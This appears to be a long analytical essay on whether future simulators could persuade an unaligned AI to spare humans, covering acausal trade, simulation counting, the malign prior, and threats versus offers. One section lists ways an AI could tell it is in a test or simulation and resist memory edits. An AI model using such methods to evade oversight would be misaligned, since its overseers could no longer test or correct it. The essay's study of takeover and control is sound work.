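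Matolcsi found this hard to reconcile with Soares's decision to work on AI safety. Quantum fluctuations influence which children people conceive, who falls ill and when wars begin. If such fluctuations could barely change the outcome, one person's work could hardly change it either, and Soares might do more good by buying malaria nets. Greenblatt quantified the objection. If the chance of a takeover would be one in 10 billion higher without Soares, and a little quantum randomness about 35 years ago determined whether someone like him was born, then luck over that period can save at least about one branch in 10 billion. Even an extra week of work because he happened to avoid an illness might save one in 10 trillion.

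Both figures are far greater than one in 4 × 10²². Greenblatt acknowledged that his argument was messy, because Soares's work may matter mostly in worlds where alignment was achievable anyway. Soares agreed that his choices matter most in such worlds, but said other worlds could still be far beyond saving. Greenblatt's argument therefore makes extreme odds look less likely but doesn't rule them out. Greenblatt also conceded that trade would be difficult if only one branch in 10 billion survived.

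A young AI may not know which kind of world it is in. Matolcsi suggests three ways for simulators to take advantage of this:

- They could simulate civilizations less competent than ours, so that an AI would suspect its own makers were unusually bad at alignment and that others had done better.
- They could give some simulations a much smaller universe. An AI might then wonder whether its own universe is small compared with the one outside.
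- They could alter an AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances. An AI in base reality that reached a low estimate would then have less reason to trust it.

Matolcsi is uneasy about the ethics of altering a simulated mind. The plan to simulate smaller universes also has a limited effect, because an AI that sees a universe the size of ours can't be in one of the small simulations our descendants would run. It would have to suspect that a civilization in a still larger universe was simulating it.

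### Help from other evolved life

Greenblatt thinks the buyers could include other species. He guesses that evolved beings, or their aligned AIs, control about half of all resources. He expects them to care a lot about not being exterminated, and to be willing to give up some resources to rescue others or to insure themselves against the same fate. He estimates that keeping humans from being killed would take about one part in 100 million of expected resources. Even if evolved life controls only a thousandth of all resources, he thinks it could provide this by spending about one part in 100,000 of what it owns. He doesn't claim that anyone ought to do this, only that people and aliens probably would.

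Soares answered that this insurance would take a lot of resources, because the same facts that make alignment hard for humans probably make it hard for other species. He also objected to giving human promises credit for a rescue by strangers. A child who sees a firefighter save someone may sincerely say that he would do the same if he were big and strong, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi thinks the comparison fails if the rescuers are genetic copies of people alive today, because the copies' decisions would be closely related to ours.

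Soares argued that distant rescuers would also struggle to identify whom to save. They would have to guess which civilizations had existed and failed, and could waste nearly everything on plausible ones that never existed. He compared this to working out how gas in a box was arranged billions of years ago, when it was squeezed into one corner. Describing a plausible arrangement of the gas today is easy, but almost none of these arrangements, traced back in time, would lead to that corner. If one related branch in a billion survived, and it still had to guess the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions to identify whom to save, it could not buy a star.

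Soares later withdrew this argument. Matolcsi had offered him a bet to be decided by a panel of judges, and while they negotiated the terms, Soares accepted that rescuers don't have to reconstruct any particular lost civilization. They could watch evolved species in their own territory, wait until one was about to release a misaligned AI, and offer that AI a trade. Other AIs should accept similar offers if they can't tell whether they are being watched too. Soares also conceded that the share of aliens who would pay because of such an agreement is not vanishingly small.

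He still thought the hiding was unnecessary. Aliens could appear and buy a captive species from its AI for one star, then give the species another star to live on. He thought whoever buys humans might do so on a whim, so people should expect a strange future and not necessarily a pleasant one. Distant sympathizers might also need fewer resources to recreate humans in a simulation than to buy the originals' survival from an AI.

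### The cost of delay

The AI may give up much more than a planet if sparing humans slows its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that it would lose at most one part in 100 million for each year of delay, assuming that expanding aliens are at least 100 million light-years away. If they were closer, they would probably have conquered the Earth already. At nearly the speed of light, a year's delay loses the AI roughly one light-year of that distance. The fraction of space lost could be about three times as large if aliens were approaching from every side, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

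If humanity won, it would have to spend some share of its resources to compensate the AI for a year's delay. The bargaining bound, calculated with Matolcsi's figure, gives that share.

| Humanity's chance of winning | Share needed for one year's delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | One part in 11 million |
| 1% | One part in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | One part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | Everything |
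| 1 in 10 billion | 100 times everything |

Matolcsi's proposed budget of one part in ten million is enough only if humanity's chance of winning is above about 9 percent. If the chance is 1 percent, the winners would have to offer ten times as much. If it is one in 10 billion, Greenblatt's figure, everything they owned would compensate the AI for less than four days of delay. Matolcsi acknowledged in his exchange with Soares that odds of one in a billion would make it hard to secure humanity's survival if sparing humanity delayed the AI by a year.

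These odds are far better than one in 4 × 10²², so the trade can fail well before the survivors become too poor to buy a star. How soon it fails depends on how long humans really delay the AI. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi doubts that a careful AI would launch probes at once. It would want to make sure it could control its successors, and to think through simulations and distant trades, before sending machines where it could not easily recall them. Meanwhile, it could build its factories on Mars, and some AIs might not care about a few stars at the edge of the reachable universe. If sparing humans delayed expansion by only a day, a humanity with a 1 percent chance of winning would have to spend less than three parts in a billion of its resources.

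## Whether the number of simulations should matter to the AI

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi proposes offering a young AI large rewards and running enough simulations that it thinks it is probably in one. Any AI that wants planets has a reason to care about the rewards. Whether it should also care about the number of simulations depends on how it thinks about its own copies.

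### Counting copies or choosing a policy

If an AI counts copies to work out which one it is, and believes there are a million simulated AIs in its position and one real one, it concludes that it is almost certainly simulated. An AI that chooses a policy for all its copies doesn't need to know which one it is. The copies all reason alike and will make the same decision, so it compares what happens if they all spare humans with what happens if none of them do. Soares holds a view of this kind, and thinks that when an agent exists in several identical places, there is no further fact about which one it really is until the copies see different things.

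Suppose humanity has a 1 percent chance of winning and would set aside 10 million planets for rewards. It could run a million simulations and offer 10 planets in each, or run one simulation and offer all 10 million there.

| | A million copies, 10 planets each | One copy, 10 million planets |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a friendly simulation, by headcount | 99.99% | 1% |
| Total reward if humanity wins | 10 million | 10 million |
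| Expected gain from a policy of sparing humans | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected loss from that policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A paperclip maximizer that chooses a policy has no reason to prefer either plan. It wants as many planets as possible covered in paperclips, and it doesn't care which copy covers them. Another million copies with no reward would not change its decision.

An AI that sets its credences by counting copies may not be influenced by the number of simulations either, if it also considers how much it could gain. Under the first plan it is almost certain to get 10 planets, and under the second it has a 1 percent chance of getting 10 million. In both cases its expected gain is about 101,000 times its expected loss. The number of copies matters only if the AI uses its credences in some other way, such as ignoring any possibility as unlikely as 1 percent.

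Matolcsi accepted this in the comments on his post. He would still spread the planets over a million simulations, in case the first AI to take over reasons more like a person than like an ideal maximizer. One commenter thought the millions of simulations were mostly a distraction from the underlying trade.

Copies would matter more to an AI that cared about its own experiences. Simulators who ran a million copies of it would control a million of its lives, while base reality would contain only one. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle shows why it is hard to say how much the additional lives should count. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads? Some people answer 1/2, because the coin is fair. Others answer 1/3, because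 if the experiment were repeated many times, only about a third of wakings would follow heads.

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, asks what Sleeping Beauty should bet. Suppose that at every waking she wins $2 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. She wakes once after heads and gains $2, and wakes twice after tails and loses $2 in total. On average she breaks even, as if the probability of heads were 1/3.

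The answer can change if the prize is chocolate. At each waking, she chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece with probability *p*, decided by a random number generator. If eating chocolate twice and forgetting it is twice as good as eating it once, she should be indifferent when *p* is 1/3. But she might think the second, identical experience adds nothing, so that all she wants is to have the chocolate at least once. The bet on heads then succeeds half the time. The random number generator succeeds with probability *p* after heads and 1 − (1 − *p*)² after tails, so she is indifferent when

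½*p* + ½(1 − (1 − *p*)²) = ½

This gives a *p* of about 0.38. Beauty knows the same facts about the coin in both cases, and her betting odds differ only because she values repeated experiences differently. Matolcsi therefore declines to give a probability that he is in a simulation and asks what decision depends on it. For a paperclip maximizer, the decision is about planets, which add up the way dollars do.

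### The entropy argument

Soares makes a different objection to counting simulations, which is that most would simulate the wrong world. Matolcsi had asked him to imagine that only two AIs exist, one in base reality and one in a simulation run by distant aliens. The AIs have different goals and their worlds look different, but neither can tell whether it is the simulated one. God tells both that if the simulated AI gives up one simulated planet, it will receive 10 real planets, but if the real AI gives up a planet, it will get nothing in return. Matolcsi expected both to give up a planet, even though the aliens had never copied the real AI.

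Soares thought the trick was God's announcement, which gave the two possible AIs equal weight. Without it, an AI must consider how likely anyone would be to simulate a world like the one it sees. Humanity's descendants would not know exactly which worlds had ended in a takeover, so they would have to choose from a range of plausible ones. Entropy measures how wide that range is. A distribution with 30 bits of entropy is as uncertain as 30 coin tosses, which have 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) equally likely results.

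If the simulators draw worlds from a distribution with *N* bits of entropy, each world has a probability of about 2⁻ᴺ of being drawn. Soares concludes that if the AI assigns base reality probability *p*, it should assign a single simulation about *p* × 2⁻ᴺ. At 30 bits, the simulators need about a billion simulations to match base reality, and every additional 10 bits multiplies that number by about a thousand.

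Simulators can run fewer simulations if they offer a larger reward in each, but the total reward they have to offer stays the same. If sparing humans in base reality means giving up 1 planet, that total is about 1.07 billion planets, whether they offer 10 in each of 107 million simulations or all 1.07 billion in one.

Real history also contains a lot of randomness, so Soares later clarified that *N* should measure only how much worse the simulators' guesses are than the true distribution of worlds. If they sampled worlds exactly as often as physics produces them, there would be no penalty.

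Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know the true distribution either. Suppose evolved species align their AI half the time, and each species that succeeds runs two simulated takeovers. An AI that knows only this should think it has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 meters per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and the name of the head of the company that built it. Each fact is surprising, but if the AI can't tell whether such facts are more common on real planets or simulated ones, it should be equally surprised whether its planet is real or simulated.

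Let *S* be the number of bits of surprise in everything the AI observes if it is in a simulation, and *R* the number if it is in base reality. The odds that it is in a simulation are then

2 × 2⁻ˢ / 2⁻ᴿ = 2 × 2ᴿ⁻ˢ

If *R* and *S* are equal, the odds remain 2 to 1, no matter how many details the AI observes. If its observations are 30 bits more surprising in a simulation, the odds fall to about 1 to 540 million.

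Soares and Matolcsi disagree about whether the AI may consider its world more likely to be a product of physics than of the simulators' guesswork. Soares thinks it may, because its world seems to have developed from a simple beginning under simple laws. The AI can't rerun the history of the universe to check, but he thinks it can assume the check would succeed, because no other explanation is nearly as simple. An AI in a world that only looked plausible would wrongly make the same assumption, but Soares gives such AIs almost no weight, a step he admitted felt like a hack. Matolcsi sees no reason why a young AI should know the distribution of real worlds better than a civilization with superintelligent advisers and whole galaxies to study. He agreed that his scheme would be in trouble if the AI did know better.

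Matolcsi's reply seems stronger if the AI has to rely on evidence it can check. Under Soares's assumption, simulated AIs would be just as confident as real ones that they were real. The simulators might also avoid the problem by watching species that evolved naturally in their own territory, an approach Soares accepted when he withdrew his related argument about identifying whom to rescue. The sample would then depend on physics and hardly at all on the simulators' guesses.

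Another commenter raised the objection in terms of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program that could have produced the observations so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. Each additional bit roughly halves a program's weight. The commenter expected a program that places the AI in a simulation to be longer, because it has to describe a universe and then specify where the simulation is inside it. Matolcsi answered that a program placing the AI on the real Earth has to specify where the Earth is too, and that pointing to a server on one planet should take about as many bits as pointing to a laboratory on another.

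### Capturing a predictor

The universal prior is the set of weights that Solomonoff induction gives to programs before seeing any evidence. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this prior could be "malign", because some short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might realize that someone elsewhere is using a predictor based on this prior to make important decisions, and try to influence its predictions.

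Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, gives a version that doesn't depend on program lengths. In it, humans have built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what its users will observe. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight and if they give in. By any normal calculation, they would win the war and be glad they had fought.

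But the Oracle reasons that someone could use little computing power to run millions of short simulations containing only an Oracle and what it observes, so it is probably in one of them. The most likely purpose of these simulations would be to influence Oracles in base reality that reason this way. The Oracle then considers what the simulators would want, and decides that the aliens' values are more common across the universe than human ones. The simulators would therefore show it a satisfied President if it recommended surrender and a dissatisfied one if it recommended war. It predicts that surrender will please the President, and the humans hand over their planets.

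Suppose the Oracle thinks there is one chance in a million that it is in base reality.

| Where the Oracle is | Probability | President approves of war | President approves of surrender | Real planets at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reality | 1 in a million | 90% | 20% | 1,000 |
| Simulation run to influence it | All the rest | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Given its beliefs, the Oracle is correct that the overall probability of the President approving is 99.99992 percent for surrender and 0.00009 percent for war. But the humans wanted to know which decision was better, and no planets are at stake in the simulations. Weighted by what is at stake, war scores 0.000001 × 90% × 1,000, or 0.0009, and surrender scores 0.0002, so the humans should fight.

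The number of simulations matters a great deal to this Oracle because its users have asked it only for probabilities. A simulator can dominate its predictions by running many simulations, without giving anyone a planet. An AI that weighs stakes is much harder to influence this way, because more copies in tiny simulations add very little to what its choice can affect. A simulator who wants to change its mind has to offer something it values in the outside world. Matolcsi regards such an offer as a fair deal rather than a trick, and his own scheme makes one.

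He applies the same reasoning to himself. He suspects that simulators are especially interested in how people think about simulations, so he thinks he is probably in a brief simulation while he writes about the subject. He gives a decent chance that a sign will appear in the sky thanking him for his work. But he would decline a friend's offer of a $100 bet on it, because money is worthless to someone about to be switched off. He bets as though he were in base reality, where the money could do the most good, and advises readers not to change their lives because of the argument.

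The humans in the Oracle's world have evidence that it lacks. In the story, a farmer whose planet has gone to the aliens asks why anyone would simulate his hard life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good point if he existed outside the one sentence it had heard him speak. So the Oracle's probabilities could be the wrong ones for the humans to use, even if they sincerely asked for probabilities.

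The many-gods objection applies here too. One commenter argued that the Oracle does not know who is simulating it, and that humans who had already won might be running simulations to cancel out the aliens' influence. Another thought that no amount of computing could reveal the simulators' values, since computing power is useful for almost any goal. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligence would learn at least a little about what simulators tend to want, which would be enough to affect the predictions of an Oracle that reports only probabilities. If 51 percent of the simulations rewarded surrender and 49 percent rewarded war, the Oracle would predict more approval for surrender, because base reality contributes only a millionth of the total.

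Matolcsi also thinks every possible simulator would like humans to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want, on average, and does it. If he is right, an agent could serve simulators with opposed aims without knowing which of them was watching. But what this AI did to humans would depend on which aims were most common, so we can't conclude that it would spare them.

Several readers thought the Oracle was defective, because it predicted simulated worlds well and the real one badly. If its designers could make it care only about accuracy in their own world, it would disregard the simulations. Matolcsi accepts that ordinary training would not produce an Oracle like the one in his story and treats the case mainly as a thought experiment.

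In Christiano's version, the simulators might need only one simulation, provided that it ran somewhere easy to describe. Counting fails in an infinite universe, so each moment needs a weight, or measure, and the universal prior gives more weight to moments that a short program can locate. Matolcsi finds this bizarre because it makes people's experiences count for more if they live near something conspicuous, such as the hottest object in the known universe. He has no better measure to suggest, but he thinks the argument works without one if the simulators live in a universe like ours and run enough simulations.

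### Whether an AI could detect a simulation

All of this assumes that an AI can't find out whether it is in a simulation. If it could, even an AI that chose one policy for all its copies might decide to spare humans in simulations and take the Earth in base reality. The simulators would then learn nothing useful from watching the simulated copies, and would have to predict what the AI would do if it knew it was in base reality.

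Soares doubts that anyone can keep a superintelligence unsure of something its makers find obvious. He was criticizing a plan to make an AI behave by leaving it uncertain whether it was still in training, and he listed some of the ways it could recognize the real world:

- The real world is the first place large enough to explain how the AI and its makers came to exist.
- It contains far more computing power than the AI has, which the AI could confirm with experiments on the flow of fluids.
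- It responds to the AI in ways that are hard to fake. If the AI made brilliant trades on a stock market, a billion human trades might follow in reaction to them.
- Its laws are very simple. Soares suspects that the source code of the video game Minecraft is more complicated than the laws of physics.

The makers could try to fake the results by editing the AI's memories. The AI could guard against this by, for example, finding the prime factors of an enormous number, which takes a great deal of computing, and using them in many of its later decisions. If the factors were false, mistakes would appear everywhere. Soares thinks that people who understood an AI well enough to defeat every such test could build a friendly one instead. *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar argument about putting an AI through a series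 of nested simulations.

These are strong objections to a plan for present-day humans, who have fewer resources than the AI they hope to fool. Matolcsi's simulators would have galaxies and superintelligent help, while the AI would have only just taken over one planet. The AI can't set a test that needs more computing than its own world seems to contain, so simulators with much more could do the calculation instead of faking the answer. They could also alter what its sensors report. Matolcsi adds that the AI can't know what kinds of computer exist outside its world, or even whether the same physics applies there. His fallback is to use physical planets surrounded by a shell of fake stars, where experiments with fluids would work normally because the fluids would be real.

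Soares thinks a universe with laws as simple as ours occurs mostly in its own right and only to a small degree inside simulations, so an AI could discount the simulations even if they were perfect. This claim about measure faces the same difficulty as the entropy argument, because the AI cannot observe how much weight each possibility has.

An AI might also use the simulators' morals to work out whether it is in a simulation. If they refused to create conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that they had not created it. Matolcsi would therefore allow conscious AIs in his simulations, on the condition that each ends up glad to have existed. He can't cover the case of an AI that is permanently miserable but still wants to turn the universe into paperclips. It could infer that no decent simulator would have made it, and kill everyone. A happier AI might try to create such a being to see whether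 anyone stepped in. That would break Matolcsi's rule against testing for a simulation, and he says the simulators would stop the AI before the miserable being existed.

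## What separates a threat from an offer, and what an acausal threat requires

Simulators who want an AI to spare humans can reward it for sparing them or penalize it for harming them. In the formula for simulation deterrence, *r* is the difference between what the AI gets for sparing humans and what it gets for harming them, so a reward of 10 planets has the same effect as a penalty worth 10 planets. But an AI with a refusal policy, a settled disposition not to give in to threats, would consider the reward and ignore the penalty. To predict how such an AI would respond to its simulators, we need to know whether they are making it an offer or a threat.

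People who study conflict between AIs need the distinction too. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works to prevent futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, thinks that threats by powerful AIs, or by people using AI, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. It is especially concerned about threats against altruistic values, since an extortionist can pressure altruists by threatening to hurt those they care about.

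### Two tests for a threat

A proposal is a threat if it passes both of these tests:

- **Harm test:** the target would be better off if the proposer had never considered the proposal.
- **Purpose test:** the proposer would have no reason to make the proposal to a target who was certain to refuse.

A shop that sells hamburgers for $5 passes the purpose test, because it gains nothing by advertising to people who will never buy one. It fails the harm test, because those people are no worse off for hearing about the hamburgers. A burglar who breaks in without asking for anything passes the harm test, but he isn't making a threat because he fails the purpose test: he isn't trying to change anyone's behavior.

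Suppose a neighbor is playing loud music and says he will turn it down for $10. If he would have played it that loud anyway, he is making an offer. If he is playing it only to get people to pay him to turn it down, he is making a threat. The listener has the same choice in both cases, to pay $10 or put up with the noise. The difference is what the neighbor would have done if he had never thought of asking for money.

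Tobias Baumann, who writes about the risk of extreme future suffering, gives a numerical example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
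| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

*Extortion and trade negotiations* lists conditions for extortion that this example meets. The extorter likes surrender best, but the victim prefers the default, in which nobody makes a threat. Carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default. A trader who threatens to walk away from a deal is not an extorter, because walking away returns the other person to the default. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* similarly defines blackmail as forcing someone to choose between two options that are both worse than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer.

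These definitions mostly agree with the two tests, but Baumann says only that carrying out a threat *usually* leaves the extortionist worse off. If Alice enjoyed ruining Bob so much that she would have pressed the button even if she had never thought of asking for money, she would be an enemy who might accept a bribe. Her proposal would fail the harm test, because Bob would have lost everything without it.

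The definitions all depend on identifying the default, which Baumann admits is vague. He considers defining it as what the proposer would have done if it were just maximizing its own utility. *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses the Cuban missile crisis to show how easily people can disagree about the default. For the Americans, the default was that there were no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each side could therefore regard the other as the one making threats.

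Philosophers have a similar problem with coercion. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most work on it since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay compares a proposal with a baseline, the target's situation beforehand. Nozick's baseline was the normal and expected course of events. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they expected to be, but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", close to the harm test, which takes away whatever the proposer contributes to the situation.

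What people expect can also differ from what they are entitled to. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and then proposes to skip a beating in return for some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary day, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick thought the baseline the slave prefers should decide, which makes the proposal a threat.

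### Paying an AI for mercy

Choosing a baseline is even harder with simulators, because the proposer may also have created the target. The AI could compare its situation with never having existed, with living quietly on a server, or with being left alone in its simulated world.

Matolcsi's simulators give an AI 10 planets if it spares humans, and usually give it a server to run on if it refuses. If they had never considered the scheme, they would not have run the simulation, and the simulated AI would not exist. If the AI prefers a server to nonexistence, the proposal fails the harm test and is an offer. Matolcsi makes this argument in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, and says that AIs with most goals would probably be glad that their simulated copies existed. He agrees with Soares that simulators should never threaten an AI with torture.

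The AI has to choose before it knows whether it is in a simulation, and at that point it has good reason to welcome the proposal. In the earlier example, with a credence of 2/3 that it was in a simulation, it expected to gain about 6.7 planets and lose about 0.33. If it then learned that it was in base reality, it would have given up the Earth for nothing, and it would wish that humans had never thought of the scheme. That regret doesn't make the proposal a threat, just as insurance isn't a threat to people who wish they hadn't bought it because their houses never burned down.

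Soares pointed out in his exchange with Matolcsi that another kind of AI would still see a threat. This AI cares about its own experiences, weighted by how many copies have them. His point is easiest to see if the AI wants its copies' lives to be good on average. Suppose it values ruling the universe at 100 (99 if it spares humans), living with 10 planets at 20 and living on a server at 5. Suppose also that there is one original and two simulated copies, all equally real.

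| | Original | Each copy | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs simulations | 100 | None exist | 100 | 100 |
| Simulations, and the AI spares humans | 99 | 20 | 139 | 46.3 |
| Simulations, and the AI refuses | 100 | 5 | 110 | 36.7 |

If the AI adds up the value of its copies' lives, the simulations make it better off even if it refuses to spare anyone. If it averages that value, the simulations make it worse off whatever it does, so the scheme passes the harm test. The scheme also passes the purpose test if the simulators' only aim is to save humans, because they would have no reason to run the simulations for an AI that was certain to refuse. Soares concluded that an AI of this kind would ignore the scheme. Matolcsi could reply that he is mainly bargaining with paperclip maximizers, which count planets rather than experiences.

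### Shutting down AIs that harm humans

If the simulators offer no reward and shut down any AI that harms humans, the result of the harm test depends on what they would have done without this rule.

- If they were running the simulation to study history and would have let it continue, the rule makes the AI worse off. It must either give up the Earth or be shut down.
- If they would have ended the simulation at the takeover anyway, as Miller and Turchin expect of simulators who study rivals, letting merciful AIs continue is an offer.
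- If they created the simulation only to apply the rule, the AI would not otherwise exist. Even an AI they shut down has lost nothing by comparison, provided that its short life was worth having.

The AI faces the same choice in all three cases and may have no way to learn which one it is in.

The purpose test depends on why the simulators shut AIs down. If the simulated people are conscious and the simulators want to protect them, they would stop a murderous AI even if they knew that doing so would deter no other AI. The rule would then defend people, so the AI should expect the simulators to enforce it whatever its attitude to threats. But if the simulators only want to influence AIs in other branches of history, they have no reason to create an AI that is certain to refuse. Nelson's 2007 proposal fits this second case, since he wanted to run a copy of the rogue AI only to affect the original.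 In 2012, he listed as a possible failure that an AI might treat the arrangement as coercion and ignore it.

Baumann distinguishes extortion from retaliation, which is harm done in response to someone else's harmful or uncooperative act. He thinks people accept retaliation because it encourages cooperation and benefits most of them, whereas extortion leaves most people worse off. Laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency are technically extortion to a complete egoist, but most people consider them legitimate because they may need help someday. A rule against killing humans could be legitimate in the same way, though an AI that is certain it will never need such protection has less reason to agree. Baumann notes that agents may similarly stop supporting measures against extortion once they are confident that nobody will extort them.

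### Survival as a reward

The choice of baseline matters most for Matolcsi's offer to AIs that mainly want to survive. The simulators turn off such an AI with a probability that depends on what it does. It is certain to survive if it hands over power to a successor with human values, has a 50 percent chance if it keeps power but spares humans, and has at most a 25 percent chance if it harms them unnecessarily.

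For an AI that wants only to survive, these odds can be better or worse than the baseline. The baseline in the table is an assumed 90 percent chance of survival for an AI left alone in its simulation.

| Baseline | Hands over power: 100% | Keeps power, spares humans: 50% | Harms humans: 25% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistence (0%) | Better | Better | Better | Offer |
| Left alone (90%) | Better | Worse | Worse | Part offer, part threat |
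| Quiet server (100%) | Same | Worse | Worse | Threat |

The philosopher Hillel Steiner coined the word "throffer" for proposals like the one in the middle row, where the target gains by complying and loses by refusing. His example was "Kill this man and receive £100; fail to kill him and I'll kill you."

Matolcsi chooses nonexistence as the baseline. He wants the AI to benefit from being created whatever it does, partly because he thinks this is morally right and partly so that his proposal won't count as a threat under decision theory. This is a good reason to leave even the worst-behaved AI some chance of survival. But a chance of "at most" 25 percent could be zero, and then the AI would gain nothing by existing.

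The quiet server is also a plausible baseline, because Matolcsi promises one to AIs that refuse his ordinary offer. A survival-seeking AI could ask why he would turn it off when he lets an uncooperative paperclip maximizer live. Like the slave in Nozick's example, it could claim that the baseline should be how a decent simulator would treat it. Matolcsi thinks simulators must ensure that an AI ends up satisfied with having been created, but he doubts that they always owe it eternal life. But if the AI's baseline is certain survival, he has nothing better to offer it, so any incentive has to be a penalty.

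An AI that doesn't know whether it is simulated may also compare its chance of survival with what it would have been if nobody had run the simulations. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations and a 10 percent chance that it is in base reality, where it would survive whatever it did to humans. If it harms them, its chance of survival is 0.9 × 25 + 10, or 32.5 percent. If it spares them but keeps power, its chance is 55 percent. It can be certain of survival only by handing over power. Without the simulations, it would have been in base reality and certain to survive, so it may well see the scheme as a threat. An AI that wants as many surviving copies as possible would welcome the simulations, because they can only add to the number.

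### Harming copies to influence the original

Suppose instead that a rival superintelligence makes copies of an AI and harms them unless the original gives up some territory. If the original cares about its copies, or fears that it may be one of them, it loses something whether it agrees or refuses. This is a threat because the original would have been better off if the rival had never considered the idea, and the rival would have no reason to make the copies if the original was certain to refuse.

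Giving each copy a long and pleasant life before harming it should not let the rival avoid that verdict, even if each copy would then be better off, on the whole, than if it had never existed. A parent who threatens to kill a grown child unless the child hands over money is making a threat, even though the child would not exist without the parent. Nonexistence is a poor baseline if it excuses anything a creator does to someone whose life is good on balance. It is also a poor baseline here because the rival wants territory from the original, which the rival did not create. The harm test should therefore compare the original's situation with what it would have been without the proposal.

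A threat works only if it involves something the target values. A paperclip maximizer may not care what happens to its copies, so a rival would have to threaten to destroy paperclips or prevent some from being made. Simulators with good intentions could also threaten an AI by accident. Matolcsi suggests that an AI that is miserable but wants to keep running might see the creation of more miserable copies as a threat and refuse to cooperate.

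### What an acausal threat needs

A robber can tell his victim what he wants and show that he has a gun. An acausal extortionist can't send a message or display a weapon, so its threat needs four conditions:

1. The threatener and the target can model each other well enough to predict what the other will do.
2. The target's choice depends on its prediction of the threatener, and the threatener acts on its prediction of that choice.
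3. The threatener gains by being the kind of agent that carries out its threats.
4. The target can work out which demand the threatener is making.

A superintelligence with a copy of an AI may be able to predict it accurately, but the AI will find it much harder to predict the superintelligence. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch proposes that agents reason about each other instead of running simulations, which avoids an endless series of simulations inside simulations. A young AI would still need to know enough about a distant rival to reason about it.

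The difference in ability is greater still between humans and a future AI. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* is a post for people troubled by ideas such as Roko's basilisk, a threat against humans that a forum user imagined in 2010. One commenter on the post agreed with Yudkowsky that such extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but still worried about what would happen once advanced AI existed, because the argument might not protect one AI from another.

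Uncertainty also weakens the threat. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a particular rival exists, a 20 percent chance that such a rival would model it well enough to make the threat, and a 20 percent chance that the rival would then carry it out. The chance of all three is 0.8 percent. If giving in means losing 1 planet, it makes sense only when the threatened loss is worth more than 125 planets. A superintelligence might be able to threaten a loss that large, but its rivals might be able to do the same.

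An acausal extortionist has to find a target that already thinks about distant agents and adjusts its behavior to suit them, because it can't force anyone to notice a threat the way a robber can. Even if an AI accurately predicts the threat, the threat has no effect if the AI ignores it. An extortionist that predicts the AI won't give in has nothing to gain by making the threat. The AI also has no reason to give in if the extortionist would harm its copies either way.

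### Why anyone would carry out the threat

Once Bob has refused, Alice has no financial reason to press the button, which would cost her $500. The Effective Altruism Foundation discusses this problem in its research agenda on conflict between AIs. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing course at any later stage of the game. Carrying out a one-off threat is not part of such an equilibrium, so a target who expects the threatener to reason this way can ignore the threat.

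The agenda describes several ways around this. A threatener who plays repeatedly can build a reputation by carrying out earlier threats. Some agents may punish others even when doing so harms themselves. In the Ultimatum Game, for example, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can reject the split so that neither gets anything. People often reject unfair splits, and AIs trained with others might acquire similar habits. A threatener can also commit itself in advance by removing its option to back down.

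If Alice can commit herself, the threat is profitable when 1,000*q* is greater than 500(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that Bob gives in, so *q* must be above one third. This assumes that Bob knows about her commitment. An acausal extortionist cannot show the target its commitment or its record of past punishments. Baumann notes that a commitment is already hard to demonstrate when the punishment lies in the distant future, because the extortionist can't prove it is serious by carrying out part of the threat now.

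The target therefore has to infer the commitment by reasoning about the extortionist. If the target can't do this accurately, the extortionist would do best to let it fear a punishment and then save the resources that punishing it would take, and a target that realizes this has less reason to be afraid. If the target can infer the commitment accurately, only an extortionist that would carry out the punishment can frighten it. A purely causal reasoner might not be able to make such a commitment, and Baumann suggests that targets could ignore its threats.

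The extortionist also has to value what it demands. A rival in another universe can't collect territory in the target's universe, so it gains only if it cares how the target uses that territory.

### A copy cannot receive a special warning

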